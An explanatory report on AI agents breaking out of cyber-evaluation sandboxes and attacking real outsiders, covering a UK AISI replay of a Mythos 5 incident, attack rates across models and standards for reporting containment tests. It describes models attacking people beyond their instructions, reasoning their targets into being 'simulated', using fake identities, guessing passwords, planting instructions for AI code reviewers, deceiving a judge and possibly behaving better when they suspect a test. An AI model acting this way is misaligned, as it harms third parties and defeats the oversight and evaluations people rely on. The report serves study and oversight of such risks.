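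Telling the model not to attack worked much better than giving it information. When the researchers added a section with this rule, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that it should have stopped every time, which is fair. But the fall from 100% to 12% suggests that the missing rule was a serious fault in the original setup. Anthropic had found the same pattern when it restarted Opus 4.7's attack on a real company.

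The institute's result fits less well with Anthropic's replay of the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. In that replay, a plain statement that the machine was online stopped the model from using its original route. The wording or placement of the statement may explain the difference, or the model may have been more committed to its plan in one run than in the other.

### Bad arguments for continuing

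Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the developer was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in their answers. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that someone had planted the project for it to attack, although many human developers keep such a file. It also sometimes cited the date, which was in 2026, the year of its release.

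Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, which Anthropic had described in September. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real, so a model had good arguments available for that conclusion and few for the opposite one.

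Better evidence comes from the runs with all 16 edits. The researchers asked Mythos 5 a question about the developer after every turn, and the longer it had worked on the task, the more often it answered that the developer was simulated. The evidence did not support this change, so the work itself seems to have shifted the answers.

Of the seven models the researchers compared, six often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions, but the others showed little or none.

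### What the replay could not test

Mythos 5's 100% attack rate in the replay comes from runs that began when the model had already chosen its victim and was about to act, a point most of the original runs never reached. The rate is therefore not the chance that the model will attack a stranger during a test. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A replay from an earlier moment might therefore produce fewer attacks, and information about the developer might make more difference then.

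The edited summaries were also odd, because they described a model that had learned its target was real and kept preparing the attack anyway. A model that reads this account of its own work may treat the decision to attack as already made. In at least one run, Mythos 5 noticed that statements in the summary contradicted each other. The instruction not to attack was oddly placed too, since an evaluator would normally put a rule in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

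Even the runs without edits differed from the original. The unedited summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, and the researchers replaced these with neutral wording in every run. This was sensible for testing the effect of accurate information, but the experiment therefore cannot show how much the misleading words contributed to the original incident. In a long run, such words can make an early guess look like an established fact each time the software summarises the work.

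The edits changed the information the model had about its target and the internet. They did not fix the faulty prompt, make the task easier or switch the filters back on. The experiment therefore rules out a lack of that information as the whole explanation, but leaves open how much a hard or impossible task contributed. Researchers could test that with the same method by restarting runs from before the first attack and correcting the prompt in half of them.

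### Eight models in 100 new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each challenge had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
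|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did. The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had already reported this increase in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

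A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 also reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, which cut many of them short. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and both newer OpenAI models mostly gave the desired reason for holding back, that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

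### Two kinds of suspicion

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, which would make the test overestimate the danger. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra is the main example of the first problem. It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident. Astra's 32% figure is hard to interpret, although its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

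Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while attacking a real person, and OpenAI has found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though the work was real. These findings are a good reason not to dismiss test results when a model says it is in a simulation, but they don't show that such results accurately estimate how often a model would attack in earnest.

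The second problem affects the apparent improvement in Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often. Their low rates are therefore less trustworthy than Mythos 5's 60% rate, which is fairly trustworthy in this respect.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as the institute. It covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the analysis as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic judged the worst run about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. In six of the other eight runs, the model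 repeatedly guessed passwords for the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but the institute says it cannot confidently credit training, since the newer models may have behaved well only because they recognised that they were being tested.

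Suspicion alone can account for the whole improvement only if a newer model suspects a test in almost every run. Suppose the model would attack in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, except that it never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 80% of runs, it would still attack in 12%. To get down to Opus 5's 1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. Suspicion could be that common, since a model need not write down everything that affects its behavior.

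The replayed incident is a reason to doubt that training has removed the tendency to attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios, but in the replay both often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had prepared. Better training may have made them less likely to start an attack without making them reliably abandon one already underway. Alternatively, the replay may have looked less like a test because it came from a real run.

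A simple check would be to compare only the runs in which no model voices suspicion, but this would miss unspoken suspicion and might leave few runs for the most suspicious models. The institute is working on more realistic simulations and has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

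## What a report on a containment test should state

UK AISI could replay its worst run because it had kept the record and knew exactly what it had told the model. Most people who read about an escape don't have that information. No single standard covers what a report on a containment test should include, but academics, a testing company and government agencies have each written parts of one.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

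Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their own design work, earlier criticism of benchmarks and a study of 17 popular ones. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. An assessor gives a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, they found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics chips, overstated their ability by 31 percentage points because its checks used too few kinds of input. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, during its development. The changes reduced its overestimate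 of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Several items apply directly to sandboxes. Designers should remove everything left over from the previous task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, freeze the environment on release and supply an automatic solver to show that each task works. They should also investigate odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. The newer models scored poorly at level 4 of SandboxEscapeBench, and lower than at level 5, which calls for such a check.

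The checklist is meant to protect the score, so it helps less with containment. None of its ten items on task validity covers whether the agent can escape the sandbox. A sandbox with an open internet connection could pass all ten if the answers were not online.

### Testing the sandbox before the model

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) tests the evaluation environment itself, using 51 small programs that behave like malicious code and record what the environment lets them do. Nineteen look for sensitive information, 17 try to read or change files, 8 try to communicate with the outside and 7 attempt something damaging, such as filling the disk.

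Rabin and colleagues tried the tests on Dyff, a system for assessing AI models. Its settings mostly worked as intended, but the tests revealed some environment variables, which a program inherits and which can include passwords. The team then reviewed that part of the configuration. A sandbox doesn't need to block all 51 programs, since some only look up harmless facts such as the time zone. The results are useful because the evaluator can compare them with the plan.

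The eight communication tests would probably have detected the open connection on the machine that Claude Opus 4.7 used. They might have missed the routes that Anthropic's other models took, through credentials found in the exercise and through the machines under attack, unless someone had also run the tests from those places. They would not have revealed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service.

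Some model providers offer web search that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. This can give a model another route to the internet. METR describes a mode of its testing software that rejects requests for such tools. The error message doesn't mention the setting that would allow them, because the model under test might read it.

Written restrictions also need testing. Rashidi recounts a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, which found that 69% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Evaluators have a better model in Data Safe Haven, a system for holding sensitive research data. Its *Security evaluation checklist* requires the checker to verify that a rule blocks outgoing traffic and that no higher-priority rule overrides it.

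### Irregular's changes and its critics

Irregular, which ran the wrongly connected tests, announced several changes in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with the customer, and to check before every run whether a fictional company name now matches a real one. It is also expanding manual review and has set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It promised a white paper on best practices, including when a test should have internet access.

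Irregular also argued that the incident it examined is weak evidence about any particular model's skill. The real website lacked several common protections, and most leading models could easily exploit it. An escape report needs this kind of statement about setup quality, although Irregular had an interest in making the incident look minor.

The numbers in the post are much less useful. Irregular put the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but gave no total for either. If it ran a million simulations, there could have been almost 100 incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey: "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three different explanations for the matching name: an oversight, an obscure website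 that its check missed, and the general risk that someone registers a name later. Checking names again before each run directly addresses only the last of these.

One criticism seems mistaken. The Record reported that the post did not say whether Irregular had notified the affected organisations, but the post says Irregular made sure they were told.

The Record contrasted the post with UK AISI's incident report, which named the models and gave the number of incidents and the detection times. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Detection and containment times let readers judge the monitoring as well as the model.

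### Guidance from US agencies

In late 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, published advice on detecting cheating in evaluations. It had been running a well-known programming benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly recommend either setup, and CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. It recommends that evaluators publish transcripts or, if they can't, at least the configuration and the method they used to review the runs.

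CAISI also rewrote its instructions to models. Its old prompt for CVE-Bench banned looking up additional details about a flaw, even though a human researcher would reasonably download the program's source code. The new prompt allows models to look up such details but forbids looking up ready-made attacks, and it warns that an attempt fails if the model uses a different flaw. CAISI now runs programming tests offline. In its hacking tests, it allows package installation and access to a few approved websites. This is a sensible compromise, but OpenAI's agents escaped through package installation in 2026.

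In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include collecting evidence, validating monitors, checking containment before restarting, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test sandboxes.

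The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls or policies. A count of these incidents therefore does not measure how many sandbox escapes occurred. The definition would exclude Claude Mythos Preview's escape in April, because the simulated user had asked for it, but might include posting the exploit online. It could also include the intrusions from Irregular's machines, even though no barrier failed, because it covers implicit limits on a task.

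### What system cards disclose

System cards usually describe planned tests better than unexpected events. OpenAI's 2024 card for o1-preview described the conditions of its hacking challenges but not how often the two faults had occurred. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview documented its Firefox test far better than the escape.

Contractors hold some of the relevant information. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* notes that OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. A developer that publishes a contractor's result needs to know how the contractor set up the test, as Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular showed.

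### Ten items for a report

The list below combines these proposals with the gaps in the earlier cases. Each item prevents a particular misreading.

| What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The intended barrier, its date and the fixes installed by then | An open door passes for a defeated lock. |
| What the model was told, including which systems it could touch | An ordered escape looks like disobedience. |
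| Any independent check before the run, and what it left out | Readers assume that the sandbox matched its plan. |
| Expert solving time, and whether it is measured or estimated | A long, clever-looking transcript passes for a hard task. |
| Results for weaker models in the same sandbox | An old ability looks new. |
| Number of attempts and token budget | One lucky run looks like a reliable skill, or a short failure like an inability. |
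| Which safeguards were on | Readers expect the released product to act the same way. |
| Who or what was monitoring, and whether they could stop the run | Success on an unwatched network looks like success against defenders. |
| The route taken and the route planned | The model gets credit for a skill it did not use. |
| Faults found, runs discarded and the reasons | A selected set of runs looks like the whole test. |

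A report can cover some of these details briefly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), an OpenAI paper, describes its sandbox in two paragraphs. They cover what the sandbox should prevent, the software that separated programs from the host, and a firewall that blocked every connection except those needed to control the experiment.

Expert solving time takes more work to measure. If nobody can run timed trials, a published scoring method is better than an adjective such as "sophisticated". Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* mentions one, SOLVE, for rating the difficulty of hacking tasks. A report without room for all ten items should at least include the route taken, a weaker model's result and the number of attempts, which would have settled much of the argument over Mythos Preview.

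### One test, reported twice

Suppose a fictional developer tests a new model called Heron, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI breaks out of secure test environment". The developer had planted a known flaw in the sandbox. After the first test, it found that it had also left a default password on the machine outside the container, so it removed the password and tested again. It ran its previous model, Wren, in both versions. A full report could fit in a table:

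| Item | Fictional report |
|---|---|
| Intended barrier | A container inside a virtual machine with no internet access. It had one planted flaw and every other fix available on 1 October. |
| Instructions | Leave the container and fetch a flag from the outer machine. Both machines were in bounds, and the models got no hints. |
| Independent check | A second team ran 51 automated tests inside the container and found no fault. It did not try to log in to the outer machine. |
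| Expert time | Three professionals took a median of 95 minutes with the planted flaw and 5 minutes with the password. |
| Weaker model | Wren escaped in 19 of 50 runs in the first test and in none of 50 in the second. |
| Attempts and budget | Heron had 60 runs in the first test and 50 in the second. Every run had a budget of 20 million tokens. |
| Safeguards | Off for both models. With safeguards on, Heron refused the task in 48 of 50 extra runs. |
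| Monitoring | Staff recorded alarms but let the runs continue. In the second test, an alarm came before 4 of Heron's 5 escapes. |
| Route | In the first test, Heron escaped 21 times with the password and 3 times through the planted flaw. Wren always used the password. In the second test, Heron used the planted flaw every time. |
| Faults and discarded runs | The developer discarded 10 of Heron's first 60 runs because the container never started. |

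A reader who sees only the headline knows that at least one escape happened but knows nothing about the sandbox. Under the earlier assumptions for a sandbox of unknown strength, a single escape should raise that reader's belief that Heron is skilled from 50% to only 59%. The increase should be even smaller if the developer made many attempts.

Heron escaped in 24 of 50 valid runs, or 48%, and Wren escaped in 38% in the same sandbox, so one escape is weak evidence of skill. If those are the rates for a skilled and an unskilled model, the likelihood ratio for one escape is 48/38, or 1.26, which raises belief in Heron's skill from 50% to 56%. Most of the escapes depended on a password that a professional could exploit in five minutes, so the first test mainly exposed the developer's mistake.

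The three escapes through the planted flaw may understate Heron's ability, because each run ended as soon as the model got out with the password. In the repaired sandbox, Heron escaped in 5 of 50 runs and Wren in none. If the two models were equally good, all five escapes would be Heron's only about 3% of the time, so Heron's improvement over Wren is probably real. Its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Heron's success rate is 3% to 22%.

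The full report supports a narrower conclusion than the headline. Heron can occasionally use a known flaw that takes a professional about an hour and a half to exploit, and Wren probably does so less often, if at all. Heron usually sets off an alarm first, and it mostly refuses when its safeguards are on. The test provides no evidence about whether Heron can find an unknown flaw. Anyone who runs similar containers has a clear reason to install the missing fix and make sure staff respond to alarms.

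### Attackers, spoiled tests and cost

An account of an escape can help attackers, so developers have good reason to be careful about publishing details. The Heron report gives the kind of weakness and its difficulty, which is enough to interpret the result, without naming a product or including instructions. An unknown flaw in a widely used product needs more caution, since even naming the type of product could tell attackers where to look. The developer can report the flaw to the product's maker and publish those details after a fix is available. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw roughly two weeks before it announced the Hugging Face incident. Developers can usually publish the number of attempts and the results for weaker models without waiting.

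Publishing can also spoil later tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the ExploitGym paper and tried to deceive the judge it describes. Models may also learn published solutions during training. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request and releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so that the others remain useful. Complete secrecy would make review harder, because CAISI found that AI reviewers were better at spotting unintended routes when they knew the intended one.

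Reporting also takes work, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises a proposed rule that an evaluation should be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome one would work as well, and that its information should justify the burden. Most of the ten items meet this rule easily because the evaluator already has the prompt, the token budget and the number of runs. Irregular generally runs a baseline model as well.

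Reading transcripts and timing experts take more work, but evaluators can limit both to the runs that matter. In the Heron example, the two models escaped in 48 of 200 valid runs, so a reviewer looking for unintended routes could start with those 48. Timing three experts on both routes would take about five hours of their working time. If a release deadline leaves too little time for this, the evaluator can publish the result as provisional and add the expert times later.

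An outside reviewer can examine what the public report leaves out. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a similar division for models that companies use internally, in which some sensitive indicators go confidentially to regulators. A reviewer with deep access could also leak information. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has published a matrix of the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access.

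The scope of a review matters as much as access. The agreed scope of METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI did not include whether the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic has since promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A reviewer of a containment test should also be able to inspect the sandbox or run a weaker model in a copy of it.

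### What regulators can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in making disclosure compulsory. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most capable models to assess and limit the dangers those models could create. Tech Policy Press reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

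By early September, the Commission had used these powers to send requests to several developers, without naming them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged those documents insufficient.

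Virkkunen said the requests concern security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One security question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. No developer could honestly answer with an unqualified yes. A more useful answer would describe the barrier and state how hard it is to get past, when someone last checked it and which models have tried to break out.

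Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) recounts that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

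The exemption applies most clearly to OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. It applies less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in July, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. The Act also excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, which means planned trials outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval. A test that reached real companies through an accidental internet connection does not easily fit that definition.

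A broad reading of the exemption would exempt the tests most likely to cause harm, since developers often run unreleased models with their safeguards off. A narrow reading could discourage developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies reportedly facing questions about the incidents, have published the most about them, whereas Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper reported it. Regulators could encourage disclosure by being more lenient with developers that report incidents promptly and completely.

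On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The October US guidance carries no such penalties, and notifying the government of an incident is one of its ten voluntary practices.
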